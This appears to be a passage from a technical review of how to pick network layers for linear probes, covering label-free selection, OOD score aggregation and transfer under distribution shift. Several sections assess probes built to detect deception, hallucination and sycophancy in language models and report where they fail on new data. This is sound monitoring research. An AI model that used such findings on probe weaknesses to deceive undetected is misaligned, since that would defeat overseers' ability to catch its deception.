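SGI does worst on decoder-only models, which include most current language models. But that test is weak evidence about probes for properties such as false answers, because it covers only multiple-choice questions and four models, each with at most about half a billion parameters. Half of the 48 combinations also use a classification-token readout, although these models have no such token. If the readout used the first token instead, that token could not attend to anything later in the question, so no layer could do much better than guessing. A later test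 on Qwen3.5-4B, which covers only six combinations, found a gain of 0.89 points, with the oracle another 2.90 points ahead.

Effective rank may also be a poor guide in decoder-only models. Skean and colleagues report that entropy drops markedly in the middle layers of these models, and the same layers often score best on downstream tasks. If effective rank drops there too, the capacity term would make SGI less likely to select good layers.

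### Comparison with a learned layer mix

Batra and colleagues also compared SGI with a learned layer mix, which trains one weight per layer on the labels. On the 191 combinations with a classification-token readout, the average scores were 0.715 for the oracle layer, 0.697 for SGI, 0.692 for the last layer and 0.683 for the mix. SGI scored 1.41 points higher than the mix without using labels.

However, more than half of that lead comes from the mix scoring below the last layer. The mix could have matched the last layer by giving every other layer a weight near zero, so the fitting probably went wrong. SGI led by 2.0 points on classification and 3.7 on sentence similarity, but the mix led by 0.1 on sentence pairs.

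The paper doesn't compare SGI with a single layer chosen by cross-validation, which would be a more useful comparison. SGI fell 1.8 points short of the oracle on average. Choosing a layer by cross-validation fell about as far short on the worst task in Acharya and colleagues' study. The tasks and models differ, but this suggests that a researcher with several hundred labelled examples would usually do better to use them to choose the layer.

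SGI saves computation. In the whole study, computing the geometry took 2.2 GPU-hours, while training the probes took 50.1. Both approaches also need the hidden states, which took another 14.2 hours to extract. The saving would be much smaller with penalised logistic regression, which is quicker to fit than the probes in this study. SGI also has an advantage when there are very few labels, because cross-validation could then easily rank the layers wrongly, while SGI's choice doesn't depend on the labelled sample.

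### Combining anomaly scores from every layer

An older method comes closer to matching an oracle without using the labels the oracle needs. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) covers out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, or flagging texts unlike those a classifier was trained on. Detectors usually measure how far a text's last-layer hidden state lies from those of the training texts. The paper reports that the last layer was rarely the best and that the best layer changed with the kind of unfamiliar text, so its method uses every layer.

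1. At each layer and for each class, compute an anomaly score. One option is the Mahalanobis distance,
$$(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu),$$
where $\mu$ is the average hidden state of the training texts in that class and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. It measures squared distance from the average, counting a deviation as larger if the training texts vary little in that direction.
2. For each class, combine the scores from all layers into one.
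3. Take the lowest of the combined scores over the classes, and flag the text if it is above a threshold.

The third step uses the minimum because a familiar text should be close to at least one class. If a text has scores of 0.4, 5 and 6 for three classes, the minimum is 0.4 and the text looks familiar. With scores of 4, 5 and 6, the minimum is 4, so no class fits well.

The paper tries two approaches to the second step. The simpler one takes the mean, median or minimum of a text's scores across layers. The other computes the same layer-by-layer scores for the training texts and trains an anomaly detector on them, such as an isolation forest, which looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The detector can detect unusual patterns across layers. Suppose familiar texts typically score 1, 2 and 3 at three successive layers. A text that scores 3, 2 and 1 has the same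 mean, so averaging misses it, but a detector trained on the familiar texts would flag the sequence as unusual. The detector can also correct for layers whose scores are on a larger scale and would otherwise dominate the mean.

Both approaches compute distances for each class, so they need the classifier's training texts with their class labels, but no examples of unfamiliar text. "Unsupervised" here means that nobody labels texts as familiar or unfamiliar.

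The paper tested the method with four models on 186 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, in English, French, Spanish and German, with up to 150 classes. It reports results comparable to those of the oracle layer, which can be chosen only by knowing which test texts are unfamiliar. This is a stronger result than that of SGI, which achieved 40% of the oracle's gain, and the method doesn't have to pick a layer. Aggregation may help less outside text. According to the paper, earlier studies of image models found no significant improvement from combining layers' anomaly scores or selecting among them.

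### Why this may not work for probes

Anomaly detection doesn't need labeled anomalies because it scores inputs by their distance from known data. A false answer, however, is usually ordinary text, and its hidden state may differ from a true answer's in only a few directions.

The toy model from earlier shows how much this matters. Suppose we know the exact distribution of hidden states for true answers, and false answers are shifted by 2.4 standard deviations along one direction out of 4,096. A probe that reads this direction has an AUROC of 0.955. The Mahalanobis distance instead adds up squared deviations over all 4,096 directions. If the noise is normal, the distance for true answers averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90.5. The shift adds only 2.4² = 5.76 to the average for false answers, so

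$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{5.76}{90.5 \times \sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.045) \approx 0.52$$

This is barely better than guessing. Averaging the distance over 32 such layers would raise the AUROC to only about 0.60, even if the noise were unrelated across layers. A text on an unfamiliar topic is easier to detect because it is likely to differ in many directions. With the same shift in each of 100 directions, the average distance would rise by 576 and a single layer would reach an AUROC above 0.999.

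For probes, the nearest equivalent is to train one at every layer and average them all. This requires labels to fit the probes but not to choose among layers. In Lee and colleagues' study, it did only slightly better on average than using the middle layer alone.

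## Checking that the choice holds on new data

Cross-validation on the training data shows which layer works best on more data of the same kind. In use, a probe may run on longer conversations, new topics or text from a different writer, and its score can then fall for two reasons. The best depth may have changed, so that a probe trained on the same data at another layer would have scored higher. Or the direction that separates the classes may have changed at every layer, so that no probe trained on the old data works well. In that case, choosing other layers doesn't help, and the probe needs training data from the new setting.

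### Telling the two failures apart

Suppose we train a probe at each layer on dataset A and score the same probes on dataset B. The AUROCs in the table are invented.

| Layer | Held-out part of A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

With only dataset A, we would choose layer 14. With dataset B as well, we would choose layer 18, which scores 0.01 lower than layer 14 on A but 0.12 higher on B.

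To see how much of the loss remains, we also train new probes on B. If the best of these scores 0.94 on held-out examples from B, layer 14's loss of 0.24 splits into two parts:

$$0.94 - 0.70 = (0.82 - 0.70) + (0.94 - 0.82)$$

Moving from layer 14 to layer 18 recovers the first 0.12. The other 0.12 stays lost at all three layers, because we fitted the probes' directions on A. The recovered 0.12 is a slight overestimate, since layer 18 has the best of several noisy scores on B. A low score at a single layer on new data can't show whether the layer is a poor choice or the directions transfer badly, so we need to test the probes across layers on labelled examples from B.

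### Moving depth in image models

The clearest evidence that the best depth can move comes from image models. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and tested them on versions with five kinds of corruption, such as motion blur and speckle noise, at three levels of severity. Averaged over 15 models, the best depth moved towards earlier layers as severity rose, and the gain over the last layer's output grew. They chose the best layer and module together by test accuracy, so part of the movement could come from a change in which module was most accurate.

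*Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) found a similar pattern for another kind of shift in a single image model with 86 million parameters. The new data differed from the model's pretraining data, though the probes were trained on the new data. The last layers were best on images similar to the pretraining data and got worse as the images became less similar.

One proposed explanation is that late layers pull the examples of each class towards their class average. This sharpens the classes the network trained on but discards detail that could help with unfamiliar images. Odonnat and colleagues note that most of the evidence for this comes from networks trained for a single task. Their own fine-tuning experiment fits the idea. Accuracy peaked in the middle of the network before fine-tuning on very different images, and rose all the way to the last layers afterwards.

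They also report that the gain from reading the best location is larger on harder datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.87. However, they measure difficulty by the error of the usual last-layer probe, and a probe with a small error has little room to improve. On a flower dataset where one model already scores 99.6%, no choice of layer could add more than 0.4 points. The corruption experiment is better evidence because it varies the shift directly.

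Moving the probe may recover only a small part of the accuracy lost under a shift. In a ViT image model with 307 million parameters, the usual last-layer probe scored 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and 74.5% on images with speckle noise. Probing the best layer and module raised accuracy on the noisy images by 3.5 points. The best layer for one shift is also not reliably the best for another. According to *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025), the best layer on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was often not the best on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, even under the same corruption.

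### Looking for the same effect in language models

None of the language-model studies discussed so far found that the best depth moves steadily earlier as the distribution shift grows. Kumar ran the closest test, training deception probes on three datasets: factual questions answered under honest or deceptive instructions, role-play, and answers that contradict the model's own apparent beliefs. Every probe scored at least 0.98 on its own dataset, but between 0.147 and 0.874 on the others.

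Kumar tested whether the choice of layer was the problem by comparing three versions of each transfer in two sizes of Gemma 3. Each probe was trained on a "source" dataset and tested on a "target" dataset. The table gives average AUROCs on the target. The second row is calculated from the differences that the paper reports.

| Probe | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Source probe at the source's best layer | 0.711 | 0.602 |
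| Same weights at the target's best layer | 0.622 | 0.441 |
| New probe trained on the source at the target's best layer | 0.663 | 0.574 |

Moving the old weights to another layer lowered the score, and retraining at that layer recovered only part of the drop. The retrained probes still fell 0.336 and 0.425 short of probes trained on the target. Kumar concludes that the directions differ between kinds of deception and that the layer is not the main problem.

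The conclusion is plausible, but the test doesn't fully establish it. The target's best layer is where a probe trained on the target does best, but a probe trained on the source may transfer best at a different layer. Scoring source-trained probes on the target at every layer would show where they transfer best. The first row is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. It should match the average of the individual transfer scores, but those average 0.575 for the 12B model and 0.418 for the 27B model.

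In another of Kumar's results, a large gain may not come entirely from depth. In the 27B model, a probe at layer 27 averaged 0.485 on answers written in eight unfamiliar styles. In a later experiment, a probe trained on the same kind of data but read at layer 34 averaged about 0.918 on those styles. Kumar attributes the difference to the layer. But the average for the 4B model also rose between the two experiments, from 0.759 to about 0.910, and Kumar mentions no change of layer for that model, so something else may have changed too. Running both layers on the same examples would show how much of the gain comes from depth.

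### Changing direction in the hallucination study

Lee and colleagues provide the clearest case of a direction that changes between datasets. Within each of their three base models, the best layer moves by at most two layers, but the mean-difference direction changes almost completely. The average absolute cosine between directions from different datasets is 0.116, compared with a cosine of 0.849 between directions from two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories.

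Estimation error can't explain this contrast. Each half of TruthfulQA has fewer examples than any of the full datasets, so its direction should be noisier, yet the directions from the two halves agree closely.

The toy model from earlier, with its gap of 2.4 standard deviations, shows what these cosines mean for a probe. If the noise is the same in every direction, a probe whose direction has cosine $c$ with the right one has

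$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{2.4\,c}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

This gives 0.955 for $c = 1$, about 0.925 for $c = 0.849$, and about 0.58 for $c = 0.116$. Because the reported cosines are absolute values, some directions could point slightly the wrong way, which would give about 0.42. Real noise varies between directions, so these figures are only a guide.

Lee and colleagues also adapted logistic regression probes from one dataset to another at the oracle layer of Mistral-7B, using 500 labelled examples from the new dataset.

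| From | To | Adapted probe | Probe trained on the new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue | 0.746 | 0.936 |
| TruthfulQA | FaithDial | 0.679 | 0.931 |
| HaluEval-Dialogue | TruthfulQA | 0.694 | 0.926 |
| HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial | 0.641 | 0.931 |
| FaithDial | TruthfulQA | 0.716 | 0.926 |
| FaithDial | HaluEval-Dialogue | 0.742 | 0.936 |
| **Mean** | | **0.703** | **0.931** |

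The paper describes this as rapid recovery, but the adapted probes reach only 47% of the in-domain probes' advantage over guessing (0.203 of 0.431). The comparison also lacks a probe trained from scratch on the same 500 examples. If that probe scored above 0.703, training on the old dataset first would be lowering the score. LayerMix wasn't part of this test, and its in-domain scores don't show how well it would transfer.

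It is less clear why the direction changes. Lee and colleagues argue that the datasets contain different types of false answer, each with its own direction. The direction might instead reflect each dataset's formatting and labelling conventions. Lee and colleagues take the agreement within TruthfulQA as evidence against this, but the two halves of TruthfulQA share those conventions as well as the type of falsehood, so both explanations predict a high cosine between their directions. Putting two datasets into the same format and measuring the cosine again would help to distinguish the two explanations.

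In the same team's pilot on generated text, the direction learned from supplied answers scored 0.477, so it failed in the new setting. This result doesn't show whether a direction learned from supplied answers at another depth would have worked.

### Held-out tests of layers chosen on training data

Choosing a layer without looking at the evaluation sets keeps the choice from inflating the scores on them, but those scores can still be low. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* chose its layers by cross-validation on the training data and then tested five probes at each chosen layer. The table shows the best probe's AUROC in each case.

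| Behaviour | Layer, of 32 | Held-out training data | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | AI Liar, 0.992 |
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | Roleplaying, 0.706 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 0.996 | Anthropic-HH, 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.976 | Arithmetic claims, 0.879 |

The same layer did very well on the AI Liar deception dataset, scoring 0.992, and poorly on Roleplaying. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive examples contain the same answer and only the system prompt makes it deceptive, whereas in Roleplaying the answers differ. The AI Liar score is less certain than the others because the dataset has only 54 examples.

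All of these scores come from the selected layers, so they can't show whether another depth would have transferred better. The paper suggests that its eight-billion-parameter model is too small, since earlier work on 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.96 on both Roleplaying and Anthropic-HH. Size probably isn't the whole explanation for high-stakes situations, because the paper also cites a comparison by McKenzie and colleagues in which the same kind of probe scored 0.887 on an 8B model and 0.916 on a 70B model, a much smaller difference. McKenzie and colleagues probed their 70B model at 39% depth, while layer 20 is at 62.5%. Testing probes at each layer on Anthropic-HH would show whether the later layer contributed to the lower score.

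### Choosing a layer with several datasets

If we have several labelled datasets, we can choose the layer by how well its probes transfer instead of how well they fit one dataset.

1. Collect datasets that differ in the ways that new data are likely to differ. Kramár and colleagues identify long contexts and conversations with several turns as shifts on which probes struggle, so these are good candidates.
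2. Reserve one dataset for the final test.
3. Leave out one of the remaining datasets. Train a probe at each layer on the others, with the scaling computed from those others too, and score it on the dataset left out. Repeat this for each dataset.
4. For every layer, compute the mean or the lowest of these scores, and choose the layer with the highest result.
5. Refit the probe at that layer on all the datasets used for choosing, and score it once on the reserved dataset.

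With four datasets for choosing and 32 layers, this takes 4 × 32 = 128 regressions, plus one for the refit. We can also include bands as candidates, without further training during selection, by averaging the probes' predictions over each run of, say, five adjacent layers.

Choosing the layer with the highest mean score makes sense if the probe will be used on a mixture of data like the datasets we have, while choosing the one with the highest minimum score is better if the probe mustn't fail badly on any of them. In the invented example, layer 18 is best by both rules, with a mean of 0.88 and a minimum of 0.82 on datasets A and B. If we add a third dataset, C, on which layers 14, 18 and 20 score 0.93, 0.78 and 0.81, their means become 0.860, 0.847 and 0.843, and their minimums 0.70, 0.78 and 0.80. Layer 14 then has the highest mean and layer 20 the highest minimum. With so few datasets,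 adding one can easily change the choice, so it's best to fix the rule in advance.

The lowest score is also sensitive to small datasets. With 27 examples per class, as in AI Liar, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the lowest score could come from such a dataset by chance.

### Depth zones in speech models

In *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, Beheshti, Rostami and Chen (2026) choose layers by probe accuracy across datasets. They used one dataset to train a probe at each of the 24 layers of XLS-R-300M, a speech model, to separate real from faked speech. They then ranked the layers by average accuracy on six test sets, five of which differed from the training data in recording conditions or methods of faking. Logistic regression did little better than guessing on the new datasets, so they used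 probes built from decision trees.

The best four layers were 19, 6, 17 and 7, with accuracies from 79.0% down to 76.4%. The next, layer 11, scored 76.2%, so stopping at four layers is somewhat arbitrary. Beheshti and colleagues then trained a larger classifier on these four layers together and measured its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where real and faked speech are misclassified equally often.

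| Layers | Average error on five new datasets |
|---|---|
| 6, 7, 17, 19 (selected) | 4.59% |
| 6, 11, 17, 19 | 4.69% |
| 6, 19 | 4.53% |
| 6, 7, 19 | 4.91% |
| 6, 7, 11, 17, 19 | 4.80% |
| Four deliberately poor selections | 8.74% to 25.28% |

All the selections in the first five rows lie within the range expected from different random starting points. The result therefore supports two broad zones, one in the middle of the network and one later, rather than four special layers. The poor selections came from very early or very late layers. On data like the training set, their error was 0.20% to 0.39%, compared with 0.12% for the selected layers. These differences were too small to predict how badly the poor selections would do on other data.

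The team also recomputed the ranking six times, leaving out one dataset each time. Layers 6 and 19 were in the top four every time, layer 17 was there four times, and layer 7 twice. No single dataset therefore determined the ranking. This isn't a test on unseen data, though, because the final classifier was still evaluated on datasets that had helped choose its layers, so the 4.59% error may be slightly too low. The error was 0.86% on another dataset that wasn't used to choose the layers, but that dataset contains the same kinds of faked speech as one that was.

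The zones differ between models. In WavLM Large, which also has 24 layers, the best four layers were 7 to 10, and layers 17 and 19 ranked only sixteenth and nineteenth. In a third model, XLSR-53, the best four were 14, 17, 20 and 21. A zone found in one model is therefore a poor guide to the best layers in another, even when both have the same number of layers.

### Whether a band transfers better than one layer

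None of these studies shows that averaging probes over a layer band transfers better than reading one well-chosen layer. Lee and colleagues tested transfer only with single-layer probes. CLAP beat the best single layer on new datasets in most of the models Suresh and colleagues tested, but it uses attention over all the layers instead of averaging a band.

The speech study gives some evidence against a band. In XLS-R-300M, selections made of consecutive layers or of the first several layers had error rates of about 5.9% to 6.5%, which is 28% to 42% higher than the rate for the four selected layers. A band can't cover two separate zones without including the weaker layers between them. But in WavLM Large, the four best layers form a band. Beheshti and colleagues also cite work by Serrano and colleagues in which the best single layer of XLS-R had an error of 5.6% on recordings collected online,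 while a method that pooled all the layers had 9.8%. Serrano and colleagues picked that layer based on its results on the new data, so the comparison is biased toward the single layer.

Averaging could still protect against a moved depth when we have no labels from the new data. Suppose we average the probes at layers 14, 18 and 20 in the invented example. If their noise is equally large and has a within-class correlation of 0.9, the normal model used earlier gives

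$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\frac{1}{3}\sum_i \Phi^{-1}(A_i)}{\sqrt{(1 + 2 \times 0.9)/3}}\right)$$

where $A_i$ is the AUROC of each probe alone. The result is about 0.944 on A and 0.784 on B. Averaging would therefore lose 0.006 on A compared with layer 14 and gain 0.084 on B, although layer 18 alone would still do better on B, at 0.82. If the direction had changed so that all three layers scored 0.70 on B, the average would reach only about 0.71.

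Researchers could test this on real data by running LayerMix with $K = 1$ and $K = 5$ on datasets that were not used for training or for choosing layers. If $K = 5$ beat $K = 1$ by more than the 0.002 found on familiar data, that would be the first direct evidence that a band transfers better.
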